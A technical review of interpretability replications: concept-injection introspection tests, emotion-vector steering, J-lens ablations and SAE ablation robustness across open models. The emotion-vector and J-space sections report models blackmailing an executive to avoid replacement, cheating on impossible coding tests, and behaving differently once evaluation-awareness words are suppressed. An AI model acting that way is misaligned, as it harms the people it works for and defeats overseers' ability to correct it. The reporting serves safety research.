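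Suppose a model answers a prompt "yes" with a probability of 1% without an injection and 40% with one, and otherwise answers "no". The soft measure shows a large effect. An experimenter who always takes the most likely token gets "no" both times and records a failure. One who samples answers gets "yes" 40% of the time with the injection, but if the model then names the right concept in a fifth of those cases, the strict success rate is 8%.

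| Model | What counts | With injection | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | All four conditions | About 20% | 0 of 100 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, layer 84 | All four conditions | 0 of 400 | 0 of 80 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, layer 30 | Claiming detection in a coherent answer | 31.7% | 0 of 50 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, plain prompt | Probability of "yes" | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, with document | Probability of "yes" | 39.9% | 0.8% |

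Even the output probabilities may not show a signal that is present in earlier layers. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues applied the matrix that produces Qwen's final token scores to activations at earlier layers. Under injection, the probability of "yes" approached 100% around layer 60 of 64, then fell sharply in the last few layers.

Prompt wording has a large effect, but the effect differs between models. On Llama 3.3 70B, the document that helped Qwen lowered accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, below the 50% expected from guessing. Repeating an experiment with one prompt is therefore weak evidence of what a model could report with another.

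### Detection or a push towards "yes"?

A soft measure can also make a failure look like a success, because an injection might make "yes" likelier whatever the question. The usual control is a set of questions whose answer is obviously no, but this can miss the bias. Suppose an injection raises the logit of "yes" by 4 relative to that of "no". If "yes" starts 5 below "no", its probability rises from 0.7% to 27%. If it starts 15 below, the same injection leaves its probability under 0.01%.

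*Introspection Fine-Tuning* (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B whether it detected a thought and, as a control, whether it believed that 1+1=3. The paper compared the difference in log-probability between "Yes" and "No" on the two questions. The control signal averaged close to zero, which the paper takes as evidence against a bias. But the two signals had a correlation of 0.999 across layers and injection strengths, as one would expect if the injection pushed both answers the same way.

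Results on larger models are more reassuring. Lederman and Mahowald found that on unrelated factual questions, injection usually left the ratio of "yes" to "no" inside the model at or below its normal level. They also used controls that closely resembled the original prompt. In one setting, Qwen3-235B claimed in 29% of trials to feel that it had hands, and in 16% it said that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At many layers, it was as likely to claim that another model had received an injection as that it had received one itself. Claims about its own injected thoughts were clearly more common than all these control claims at only some layers, so those layers provide the best evidence.

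Random vectors may be too easy a control here as well, because giving them the same length as the concept vector doesn't make them do the same amount of damage, as *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) points out.

### Ablations that suppress or increase detection

Macar, Yang and colleagues looked for the mechanism behind introspection in the chat version of Gemma 3 27B, using transcoders from Gemma Scope 2 (*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, 2026). Lindsey is a co-author, so this is not a fully independent check. When they injected concepts at layer 37 of 62, Gemma's responses reported a detection in about 39% of trials, with no false alarms.

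The researchers selected the 200 features in later layers that most strongly promoted "No" over "Yes", and called them gates. Many gates are most active when there is no injection, and weaken when a vector pushes the activation in either direction. When the researchers injected a vector but reset the gates to their values from a run without an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they copied gate values from an injected run into a run without an injection, Gemma claimed to detect one in up to 25.1% of trials.

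The paper calls the first edit ablation, but the edit restores the gates' activity. Setting the gates to zero would presumably make "Yes" more likely, so repeating the experiment with zero ablation might give the opposite result. The researchers also chose the gates because they promote "No", which makes it less surprising that restoring them produces more denials. Evidence from earlier features is therefore important. Hundreds of thousands of these features respond to injections, each to different concepts, and together they suppress the gates. Ablating all the earlier features connected to the most influential gate roughly doubled its activity, while ablating weakly connected features had little effect.

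Chat models have a direction in their activations that largely controls whether they refuse a request. When Macar and colleagues also ablated this direction in Gemma, detection at a lower injection strength rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. They suspect that training a model to refuse also teaches it to deny having thoughts.

Chat training nevertheless seems necessary for reliable detection. About 40% of the base Gemma model's responses reported an injected thought, whether or not there was one. Lindsey likewise found no net success in base Claude models. Across its published training stages, OLMo 3.1 32B first distinguished injections from controls after direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better of two answers. Training on example answers was not enough. These results show that other companies' training can produce the ability,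 although the independent researcher had concluded from the null result on Llama that it probably came from Anthropic's training.

A model doesn't have to be very large to detect an injected concept, either. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-4B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*. They injected a concept at one of ten token positions, or injected nothing, and the model had to give the position's label or answer "none". This avoids the bias towards "yes" and needs no judge. On injected trials, using concepts that had worked well in earlier tests, the models averaged 54%, 44% and 66% correct, where guessing among the positions would give 10%. Llama also wrongly reported a position in over a third of trials without an injection.

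The researchers found 32 attention heads in each model that influenced whether it reported a change, and one or two later heads that influenced which position it named. Resetting the 32 heads to their values from a run without an injection suppressed reports, even when the later heads still carried information about the position. When the two groups were given values from injections at different positions, the model named the position from the later heads' injection about 38% to 40% of the time and the position from the 32 heads' injection 3% to 5%.

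Zou and colleagues altered one earlier position, so attention had to carry the information to the end of the prompt. If the injection also covers the final position, as in Lindsey's protocol, an MLP can respond to it there. This may explain the different result on Gemma 3 27B, where ablating whole attention layers hardly affected detection but replacing the output of one MLP reduced it from 39.0% to 24.2%.

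### Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions. They averaged the activations for each emotion, starting from the 50th token of each story, and subtracted the average over all emotions. They then projected out the directions along which activations on emotionally neutral texts varied most. They expressed steering strengths as fractions of the typical activation length.

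The vectors influenced which activities Claude preferred. The researchers asked Claude to choose between 64 activities, two at a time, and calculated an Elo rating for each activity from its choices. Steering with "blissful" while Claude read about an activity raised its rating by 212 points on average, enough to turn an even choice into a 77% preference. Steering with "hostile" lowered it by 303.

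The researchers also gave Claude programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass. Claude cheated about 5% of the time when they steered it away from "desperate" and about 70% of the time when they steered it towards "desperate". In a scenario where Claude could blackmail an executive to avoid replacement, steering towards "desperate" increased blackmail and steering towards "calm" eliminated it. Steering towards either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail, so the effect doesn't depend only on whether the emotion is positive or negative.

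### Similar vectors, weaker effects

Hong repeated the preference experiment on the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B in *Reproducing Emotion Vector Part I*, with the same number of stories. Much of the experiment worked. In 9 of 12 scenarios that implied an emotion without naming it, the vector for the intended emotion matched best. The "hostile" vector's activity correlated with Llama's preferences at −0.71, compared with −0.74 for Claude.

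Steering did not work, as only 3 of 35 vectors changed ratings in the expected direction. The "content" vector lowered ratings by 4.6 points, and the "hostile" vector raised them by 0.7. Hong emphasises that the effects correlated at −0.962 with the vectors' original relation to preferences, but this shows only that tiny effects followed a consistent order.

Hong suggests that safety training makes Llama reject harmful activities more strongly when it is steered towards positive emotions. However, in an earlier run on the same model, with 30 emotions and far fewer stories, all ten vectors tested had effects with the expected sign, so the reversal is not a fixed property of Llama. Hong attributes the small effects to Llama's narrower range of ratings, but that range is only about 3.6 times narrower than Claude's, while the effect of the positive vector is 46 times smaller. The choice of layer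 is another possible cause, since Hong steered Llama at a single layer two thirds of the way through, whereas Anthropic steered Claude at several middle layers.

*Gemotions* repeats the blackmail experiment on a 4-bit version of Gemma 4 31B, with 100 trials per condition and a steering coefficient of 0.05. The Claude figures below are also for a strength of 0.05.

| Steering | Claude Sonnet 4.5 blackmails | Gemma 4 31B blackmails |
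|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 86% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% | 89% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% | 91% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% | 82% |

The changes on Gemma are all in the expected direction, but each is small enough to be due to chance. The high starting rate left little room for an increase, as the project's description notes. But that doesn't explain why "calm" reduced blackmail by only 4 points, since the rate had plenty of room to fall.

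A poor choice of layer could weaken such experiments too. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur et al., 2026) compared the main axis of variation among emotion vectors with human ratings of how pleasant each emotion is. The correlation peaked at 0.83 in Gemma 4 E4B and 0.76 in Apertus 8B, close to Claude's 0.81. But in Gemma it peaked at layer 16 of 42 on one set of stories and collapsed in later layers, while in Apertus it appeared only in the second half of the model. The study included no steering, so it can show where the models represent emotions but not where they use those representations.

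Emotion vectors can work even in small models. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that steering changed behaviour in open models with 124 million to 3 billion parameters. The steering also made Qwen produce Chinese tokens and Gemma produce emoji, so some of the changes had little to do with emotion.

### Emotions or situations?

Even a strong steering effect wouldn't show that a vector represents an emotion. In *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, Peiris (2026) argues that Claude's "desperate" vector may track a situation in which options are running out. Human stories describe such situations in emotional language, so the situation and the emotion are hard to separate. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview reports that the vector's activity fell once the model found a way to finish its task, even when that way was cheating.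 Peiris proposes checking whether SAE features for the situation become active before the emotion vector does.

Researchers could do this on open models with pretrained SAEs, but the existing SAE work on emotion addresses a different question. *Why Are Some Emotions Harder for LLMs?* (2026) used ablation to find features that help open models infer the emotion in a text. An average of 251 features per model, mostly in the middle and later layers, accounted for a substantial part of the effect on the right emotion's logit. The study doesn't show whether these features also influence decisions such as blackmail. To test that, researchers could ablate them in the blackmail scenario, alongside features for running out of options and matched controls.

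## Can the J-space ablations be repeated on open models?

Researchers have repeated several of the J-space experiments on open models, with mixed results. On Qwen3.6-27B, swapping one concept for another changes the answer about as often as it does on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and removing a single concept reduces the number of correct answers by just over a quarter. It is less clear that Qwen reasons through these concepts as Claude seems to. The main replications also did not repeat Anthropic's broadest experiment, which removed the whole J-space and tested fourteen kinds of task.

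### One direction for each token

The method starts from the Jacobian, a table of rates of change. If an experimenter nudges one entry of an activation at layer ℓ, every entry of the final layer's activation shifts slightly, both at the same token position and at later ones. For *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Anthropic's researchers calculated these rates on 1,000 prompts of ordinary text and averaged them:

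J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t over all prompts, all positions t and all positions t′ ≥ t

They then multiplied J_ℓ by W_U, the unembedding matrix, which turns the final activation into a score for each token. Each row of W_U J_ℓ is a direction for one token. Adding the row for "spider" to an activation makes Claude, on average, more likely to write "spider" now or later. An older method, the logit lens, applies W_U directly to the activation, which assumes that every layer uses the same coordinates as the final layer.

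Averaging discards effects that depend on the context. If a nudge raises the score of "Paris" by 1 on one prompt and lowers it by 1 on another, the average is zero. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) shows that directions dominate the average when their effects grow through the layers and stay consistent across contexts and token positions.

The average Jacobian poorly approximates what the layers do on any one prompt. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, used it to carry Qwen's activations across 39 layers, and the result matched the model's top prediction only 2% of the time. But on a riddle about the currency of the country shaped like a boot, "Italy" could still be recovered from the result.

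A model has more tokens than its activations have entries, so there are many ways to write an activation as a sum of these directions. Anthropic's researchers therefore look for a short sum with no negative weights:

h ≈ w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_k v_k, with every w ≥ 0 and k usually at most 25

The J-space is the set of all activations that such a sum can produce exactly. For any other activation, the nearest such sum is its J-space component. The component resembles an SAE's reconstruction, except that its dictionary comes from the model's vocabulary. On Claude, the component never explained more than 10% of an activation's variance beyond what random directions explained. It had meaningful content only between about 38% and 92% of the way through the layers.

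### Removing a concept or swapping two

To ablate a concept, the researchers project its direction out of the activation. To swap a source concept s for a target t, they put the two directions side by side in a matrix V and calculate

c = V⁺h

h_new = h + V(σ(c) − c)

V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V. Multiplying h by V⁺ gives the amounts of the two directions that come closest to h when added together, and σ swaps those amounts.

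Suppose "spider" has the direction (1, 0, 0) and "ant" has (0.6, 0.8, 0), which overlap because the concepts are related. The activation (3.6, 0.8, 5) then contains 3 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant", plus a third entry unrelated to either. Swapping the two amounts gives 1 unit of "spider" and 3 of "ant", for a new activation of (2.8, 2.4, 5). Projecting out "spider" would instead give (0, 0.8, 5) and also remove part of "ant".

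Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8. Neither "spider" nor "ant" was in the prompt, but when the researchers swapped "spider" for "ant" at every token position, the model answered 6. Across 50 such prompts, the swap produced the matching answer 70% of the time on Sonnet 4.5 and 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5.

The researchers also swapped the answers themselves, to check whether the direction for "ant" contains some of the direction for "6". Swapping the animals took effect about 17% earlier in the layers than swapping the numbers, as expected if Claude first identifies the animal and then looks up how many legs it has.

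### How much the J-space component does

These swaps show that J-lens directions can change an answer, but other directions for the same concept might work equally well. The researchers therefore took concept vectors of the kind used in the introspection experiments and split each into a J-space component, made of 16 J-lens directions, and a remainder. The component held only 6% to 7% of the vector's variance. They asked Claude to think of an item such as a sport and name it, and then swapped its choice for another:

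| Directions used for the swap | Target reaches Claude's top five answers |
|---|---|
| Pure J-lens directions | 88% |
| J-space component of the concept vectors | 59% |
| Remainder of the concept vectors | 5% |

The comparison favours the J-space in two ways. First, the researchers had chosen J-lens directions for their effect on token scores, and they measured the outcome by a token's rank. Second, they rescaled every edit to the same size. A component with 6% to 7% of the variance has only about a quarter of the vector's length, so rescaling enlarged it roughly fourfold compared with the remainder. The percentages therefore show which directions have more effect per unit of length, but give little information about how much each part contributes at its natural strength.

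In a second experiment, the swapped concept was not the answer, which avoids the first problem. The researchers averaged activations over prompts that implied the same unspoken concept, such as China, and again split the result into a J-space component and a remainder. Swapping the J-space component changed the answer as intended on 61% of 90 prompts, and swapping the remainder did so on 28%. When they held the concept's J-lens coordinates at their original values, the remainder's success rate fell to 6%, so most of its effect had come from later layers writing the concept back into the J-space.

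### Removing the whole J-space

Next, the researchers projected out the ten most active J-lens directions at every token position, over a range of layers. They kept the directions for the tokens Claude was most likely to write next, so that the ablation would affect its reasoning more than its ability to produce an answer.

Even when the ablation covered the widest range of layers, Claude did about as well as before on multiple-choice knowledge questions, odd-one-out puzzles, sentiment, grammatical acceptability and finding answers in a passage. Its accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero. It also did worse than the unaltered Haiku 4.5 on trivia, analogies, translation, summaries, sonnets and decoding a simple cipher. The ablation reduced accuracy on school mathematics problems much less when Claude wrote out its working, presumably because the intermediate results were then in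 the text.

Anthropic interprets this as a division between flexible reasoning and automatic processing. The researchers suggest that independence from the J-space could define "automatic" in a language model, which would make this division true by definition. The results also fit a simpler division: most of the tasks Claude could still do after the ablation involved choosing from a few options or copying from the text, while those it failed usually required words that were not in the prompt.

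A swap on a single Spanish passage is more convincing, because the input and the relevant fact stayed the same while the task varied. With "Spanish" swapped for "French", Claude identified the language as French and named Victor Hugo as a famous author who wrote in it, but when asked to continue the passage, it did so in fluent Spanish. The pattern held across eight passages.

On Sonnet 4.5 and two Opus models, ablating ten directions over a narrower range of layers made descriptions of experience sound detached and mechanical, while other disturbances of the same size did not. On Haiku 4.5, the text became incoherent before its tone changed, which may matter for smaller open models.

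### Removing the words for a test

Anthropic also used J-lens directions to suppress evaluation awareness in Sonnet 4.5. The researchers picked 28 tokens, such as "fake", "scenario" and "benchmark", that ranked highly in the J-lens on six versions of a blackmail scenario. Projecting out these tokens' directions reduced the share of responses that mentioned a test from 71% to 3%. Blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180.

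Anthropic published outside reviews by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. One reviewer, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, finds this ablation less reliable than the swaps because it may mainly stop Claude from writing words like "test", which could change how the rest of the response develops. Nanda still expects some real effect, because the unaltered model never attempted blackmail even when it didn't mention a test. About 52 of its 180 responses didn't mention one, and at the ablated model's blackmail rate of 7%, nearly four of those would have included an attempt.

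The reported comparison is with the model without ablation. Vectors about bookshelves changed GLM-5's rate of blackmail, so a better comparison would be to remove 28 unrelated tokens that are equally active in the scenario.

### Two repetitions on the same Qwen model

Nanda and two colleagues, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, repeated part of the work on Qwen3.6-27B before the paper came out. Swaps worked on multilingual prompts and on prompts with typos. When Qwen had to name an item it had chosen, swapping the item had a weak effect in the right direction. Experiments on rhyme and arithmetic failed. Nanda thinks this could be due to mistakes in the replication or to Qwen's weaker abilities.

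On two-step facts, swapping the intermediate concept changed Qwen's answers, but swapping the answer itself always worked better. This would be expected if the direction for "France" works partly because it resembles the one for "Paris". Nanda suspects that the facts Qwen could recall were too easy and included many closely related pairs like this one. The test therefore didn't show that Qwen identifies the country first.

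Wang and Reid later ran a larger set of experiments on the same model:

| Experiment | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped item reaches the top five when the model names its choice | 88% | 69% |
| Swapping an unspoken concept changes the answer as intended | 60% of 90 | 52% of 90 |
| The same swap works across different questions, such as a country's capital or language | 40% of 192 | 42% of 192 |
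| Model reports a word injected into its activations | Most trials | Never |

Qwen's result in the second row is better than it looks, because Qwen answered only 57 of the 90 questions correctly without any swap. But a success rate can't rule out that the concept's direction carries some of the answer. Ruling that out would require the comparison of layers that Anthropic made on Claude.

The null result in the last row comes from one prompt format. Earlier experiments on a different Qwen model showed that the prompt's wording can determine whether a model reports an injection.

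### Ablating one direction, then ten

Wang and Reid also tested two smaller models that reuse their layers. Ouro, with 2.6 billion parameters, passes each activation through the same 48 layers four times. Huginn, with 3.5 billion, repeats a core of four layers, 16 times in these tests. For each model, they took questions it had answered correctly, projected out one direction and counted how many answers stayed correct:

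| Direction removed | Qwen (36 questions) | Ouro (42) | Huginn (28) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The concept the question is about | 72% | 71% | 61% |
| The answer | 53% | 19% | 0% |
| An unrelated word | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The first row shows that some answers depend on the concept's direction, but most survive without it. On Qwen, the ablation covered layers 24 to 48 of 64, so earlier layers may already have used the concept. Qwen may also represent the concept in a second language. On a riddle about Italy, Wang and Reid found both the English and Chinese words for the country among the active directions, and removing only one would leave the other.

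The control is weaker than its perfect score suggests, because an unrelated word's direction is probably almost absent from the activation.

Removing more directions affected the three models very differently. When the researchers projected out the ten directions that best reconstructed each activation, Qwen kept 64% of its correct answers and Huginn kept one of 28. Removing the directions of ten random tokens left 87% to 97% correct, but this control has the same weakness.

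Qwen's 64% is consistent with Claude's near-total failure on two-step questions. The questions Qwen answered appear to be the ones from the swap test, which need only one step, such as naming the capital of France. Anthropic lists one-step recall among the abilities that can survive without the J-space.

An ablation in Ouro produced a misleading null result. When Wang and Reid removed the concept's direction only during the second of the four passes, every answer stayed correct. When they removed ten directions during the same pass, only 14% of answers were correct. The later passes could apparently restore one missing direction from the rest of the activation, but not ten. As with self-repair in ordinary models, removing one direction would, on its own, have suggested that the second pass didn't matter.

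Nanda's group found another case where ablation and steering gave different results. Four Chinese tokens with meanings such as "what does it mean" became active in Qwen on puns, lines of verse and other ambiguous text. Steering against them made Qwen miss the joke in "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat" and praise the egg's nutritional value, but ablating them had little effect.

Nanda argues that a J-lens direction only approximates the model's own direction for a concept, so projecting it out leaves part of the concept behind. Steering in the opposite direction can make up for this, but it also amplifies any error in the approximation. The steering result is therefore decent evidence that the tokens matter, but weaker evidence that Qwen depends on them.

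### A failure on GPT-2 and readings on Gemma

A hobbyist reported that the J-lens "does not work" on GPT-2. The test compared how highly the J-lens and the logit lens ranked the token the model would predict next. The logit lens ranked it higher at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. More training text didn't help.

Predicting the next token is a poor test of the J-lens, which is meant to find concepts that the model may use without saying them soon. Even on Claude, it rarely identified the next token before the last few layers. The J-lens also did worse at predicting tokens up to five positions ahead, and this result of the hobbyist's is more damaging. But the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2. The hobbyist also didn't swap or ablate anything, so the J-space interventions remain untested on that model.

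The hobbyist found that leaving the first 32 token positions out of the average when fitting the lens improved the typical rank in early layers from about 8,300 to about 400. The first token causes similar problems for SAEs.

*J-Space* (2026) applied the J-lens to Gemma 3 4B on the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has" and found the unspoken step, "spiders", at layer 21 of 34, several layers before the logit lens showed anything similar. This result comes from reading a single prompt, without any intervention.

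Repeating the ablations on Gemma 4 may take more care. *An exploration of the j lens* reports that the model's later layers shrink some directions far more than others, which spoiled an attempt to compare J-lens directions between layers.

### No dictionary to train

The J-lens appeals to outsiders mainly because fitting it takes little data and compute. Nanda used 25 prompts of 128 tokens each, or 3,200 tokens in total, while each Gemma Scope SAE took at least 4 billion. Nanda reports that ten prompts work almost as well as 1,000. Each prompt requires one backward pass for every entry of the activation, about 5,000 on Qwen3.6-27B, but the same passes serve every layer. On a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters, fitting a lens to four prompts took about an hour on eight GPUs. The directions also need no labelling, because each one belongs to a token.

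Many researchers won't need to fit their own lens. Neuronpedia's *jacobian lens* page offers lenses for models from the Gemma, Llama, GPT-OSS and Qwen families. *jspace-lenses* provides one for the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. A separate project with almost the same name, *jspace lenses*, covers five models, including two sizes of Gemma 4.

However, the J-lens has no direction for a concept that takes more than one token. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also lists this limit first. Many models split "22" into two digits, so they have no single token for that number even if they represent it internally. Swaps of number words were the least successful category on Claude, and they failed in all 48 trials on Ouro and Huginn.

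The vocabulary also differs between models. A single Chinese token in Qwen's vocabulary can stand for a phrase like "what does it mean", and Nanda suspects that English-language models have similar concepts that no single token expresses. Repeating the ablations on another model therefore still changes the dictionary, even though nobody has to train one.

SAEs don't have this restriction, and Anthropic compared the two on Claude. Only a small fraction of SAE features had decoder directions close to the J-space, and most of the others tracked syntax and other routine details. In the middle layers, the next MLP amplified J-lens directions up to about ten times as much as random ones. In the first of those layers, it amplified the SAE features closest to the J-space more than the J-lens directions. Anthropic takes this as a sign that these features may match Claude's own concepts better than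 single tokens do.

None of the repetitions described here makes that comparison on an open model. The chat version of Gemma 3 27B would be a good model to try it on, because *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* includes a lens for it and Gemma Scope 2 includes SAEs for it. A researcher could ablate a concept's J-lens direction and its closest SAE feature separately on the same prompts, with edits of equal size, and see which ablation changes more answers.

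## Does an ablation result survive a change of sparse autoencoder?

An ablation result can change when a researcher swaps one SAE for another on the same model. On Gemma 3 1B, removing features for single words significantly lowered those words' scores at 9 of 26 layers with Gemma Scope SAEs, but at 18 of 25 layers with SAEs from the research community. A researcher who had only the Gemma Scope SAEs might have concluded that most of the model's layers don't use such features.

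### The same word in different dictionaries

The Gemma 3 figures come from *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which covers 3.9 million features in six models and three families of SAEs. The paper focuses on single-token features, which fire on one word and its variants. For example, one in GPT-2 Small fires on "triangles", "Triangle" and "triangular". It is usually hard to tell whether features from two SAEs represent the same concept, because the answer depends on how someone describes them. Researchers can instead match single-token features by word, then measure the effect on that word's logit.

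To select features for ablation, the researchers compared each decoder direction with the vectors that the model uses to represent tokens at its input. They kept features that were much closer to one token than to any other. They then subtracted each feature wherever it was active and compared the change in the token's logit with the effect of removing other features of similar strength. The drop was significantly larger than for these controls in 178 of 208 combinations of layer and SAE set:

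| Model | SAEs | Layers with a significant drop | Features whose token stayed near its former rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Gemma Scope | 26 of 26 | 71% |
| Gemma 2 2B | BatchTopK | 24 of 25 | 68% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Gemma Scope | 42 of 42 | 62% |
| Gemma 3 1B | Gemma Scope | 9 of 26 | 91% |
| Gemma 3 1B | BatchTopK | 18 of 25 | 68% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Llama Scope | 31 of 32 | 98% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | Llama Scope | 28 of 32 | 96% |

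BatchTopK SAEs, the community set, resemble TopK SAEs but keep the largest feature strengths across a whole batch of tokens during training. For the last column, the researchers applied the logit lens immediately after the ablation and counted it as recovery if the token's rank was still within twice its former value. They also found that ablations with Gemma Scope and BatchTopK affected readings at later layers from nearly every starting layer, while ablations with Llama Scope did so from about a third. They conclude that Gemma Scope and BatchTopK features matter causally, while other features can make up for the loss of a Llama Scope feature.

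This conclusion about Llama Scope is weaker than it sounds because the researchers tested Llama Scope only on Llama 3.1 and a DeepSeek model of the same size and shape, so the comparison with Gemma Scope changes the model as well as the SAE. Recovery is also measured at the ablated layer, before any later layer can compensate, so the test only shows that the token never fell far in rank. A token far ahead of its competitors can keep its rank even when its logit drops a lot. On Llama 3.1 8B, the median drop in the token's logit was 0.37, compared with less than 0.01 on both Gemma 2 models.

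Comparisons within one model are better evidence. Cho and colleagues matched 627 pairs of Gemma Scope and BatchTopK features by token on two Gemma models. Removing the BatchTopK feature lowered the token's rank by 278 places on average, compared with 196 for the Gemma Scope feature. Individual cases differed much more. At layer 22 of Gemma 2 2B, removing the feature for "al", as in "et al.", lowered its logit by 2.72 with BatchTopK and by 0.38 with Gemma Scope. The number of later layers affected by an ablation usually agreed between the two sets for code and mathematical terms (93% of pairs), but seldom for function words (29%).

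When the researchers compared SAEs of equal width at layer 1 of Gemma 2 2B, JumpReLU features had larger effects than TopK features. The activation function had seemed a likely explanation because limiting the number of active features, as TopK does, might give each one a larger effect, but this result is the opposite of what that explanation predicts. The researchers therefore suspect other parts of the training recipe, such as the training text, the scaling of decoder directions, or the conversion of Llama Scope from TopK to JumpReLU after training. They reached this view mostly by elimination and did not vary each factor separately.

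One training setting, the number of features that can be active at once, changed the apparent importance of a word's feature by a factor of about four. With TopK SAEs at that layer, the average drop in the token's logit was 0.152 when 25 features could be active and 0.036 when 100 could.

### One concept in several features

SAEs can also give different results because they divide the same concept differently. Feature splitting is the simplest case. In a Gemma Scope SAE at layer 0, Chanin and colleagues found one feature for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another for a capital "L". An experimenter who wanted to remove "starts with L" would have to remove both features.

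Feature absorption, the earlier problem with the word "short", is harder to notice. Suppose "starts with S" has the direction (1, 0), the rest of the meaning of "short" has the direction (0, 1), and the activation on "short" is (1, 1). SAE A represents this activation with two features, (1, 0) and (0, 1). SAE B has a "starts with S" feature for other words but represents "short" with a single feature, (1, 1). Both SAEs reconstruct the activation perfectly, but SAE B uses one active feature instead of two, so training for sparsity favours SAE B.

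Removing the "starts with S" feature changes the activation on "short" to (0, 1) with SAE A and leaves it at (1, 1) with SAE B. Removing SAE B's "short" feature as well would give (0, 0), which deletes the rest of the word's meaning along with the first-letter information.

The absorbing feature may not look related to the concept. In Gemma 2 2B, the "short" feature's direction was only about a fifth as similar to a probe for "starts with S" as the main feature's. But it was about five times as strong on "short", so it contributed a similar amount along the probe's direction. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, and more of it in wider and sparser ones. The same ablation can therefore remove less of the concept in a wider SAE.

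A third pattern is feature sharding, in which features add nearly the same direction but fire in different contexts. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, describe two such features in an SAE for Pythia-160M. One fires on "the" and the other on possessives such as "whose", and they rarely fire together. When the researchers added either feature's direction where neither was active, the logit of "aim" rose by about 0.6. Removing only one of these features would leave nearly the same direction in place wherever the other fires.

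Zhang and Wang evaluated more than 600 SAEs and found that near-duplicate directions were more common among the features that account for most of the total activation. These features were also slightly harder to explain. A language model given only a feature's explanation ranked three passages correctly by activation 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of features and 64.1% of the time for the rest. An experimenter who ranks features by strength would remove the dominant ones first.

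### Changing only the random seed

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* trained SAEs from several random seeds on ten language models to measure how much an SAE depends on the seed, which sets its starting weights. Depending on the model, 44% to 68% of the features in one SAE had a counterpart with a similar direction in an SAE trained from a different seed.

A similar direction doesn't guarantee a similar effect, because the two features may fire on different tokens. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* tested the effects directly, though on image encoders (models that turn an image into a set of vectors), not language models. The study trained five SAEs for each of three combinations of encoder, layer and width. It removed a feature from one SAE, separately removed its closest match from another, and compared the resulting changes in the encoder's output,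 δ and δ′:

ε = Σ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ‖δ‖²

A pair passed if ε was at most 0.25. A match that produces the same change at half the size has an ε of exactly 0.25, so it barely passes.

| Encoder and layer | Features per SAE | Pairs that passed | Features that passed with all four other SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 12% | 8% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 41% | 33% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 70% | 58% |

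No pair passed when the matches were shuffled, so the passes aren't due to chance. But at layer 6 of DINOv2, 208 of the 512 pairs whose features had closely similar encoder and decoder directions still failed. The rates for language models could be quite different. Switching from one released suite to another also changes much more than the seed, which would presumably lower the pass rate.

Feature splitting does not seem to have caused most of the failures, because a combination of features from the other SAE rarely reproduced the effect. Even a fitted weighted sum of all of the other SAE's features raised the number of passes only from 1,790 to 1,852 out of 2,560 in the most favourable setting.

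This result can be reconciled with *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), which found that features that don't recur individually still span subspaces that do. Two sets of features can cover the same directions while their strengths vary differently from token to token. In that case, projecting out the whole subspace would have a similar effect with either SAE, but subtracting individual features would not.

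### Massive activations

In several models, the features with the largest ablation effects are the least likely to recur in a different sparse autoencoder. The cause is massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few entries of the activation at a few tokens. These values draw attention towards those tokens. They also make activations vary mainly along one direction, the first principal component, which accounted for 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the models that *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* examined.

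An SAE can reconstruct such a large value in many ways. Suppose the massive activation is (12, 0). One feature with the direction (1, 0) and a strength of 12 reproduces it. Two features with the directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8), each with a strength of 10, also reproduce it, because their second entries cancel. Removing one of the two leaves (6, −8) or (6, 8). This halves the large value but also puts 8 or −8 in the second entry, where the model had 0.

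Most of the damage appears to come from such inserted values. In GPT-2, removing only the part of each important feature perpendicular to the main direction reproduced 97.5% of the effect of removing the whole feature. Which features jointly produce the effect depends on the seed. On average, 47 of the 50 most important features in one GPT-2 SAE had no counterpart in another.

The paper's remedy is to subtract the component along the main direction from the activations before training the SAE and add it back to the reconstruction afterwards. The table shows the average increase in prediction loss, in nats, from removing one of an SAE's 50 most important features. An increase of 0.0966 nats means that the probability of the right next token typically falls by about 9%.

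| Model | Effect, ordinary SAE | Effect, with bypass | Top 50 that recur, ordinary SAE | Top 50 that recur, with bypass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
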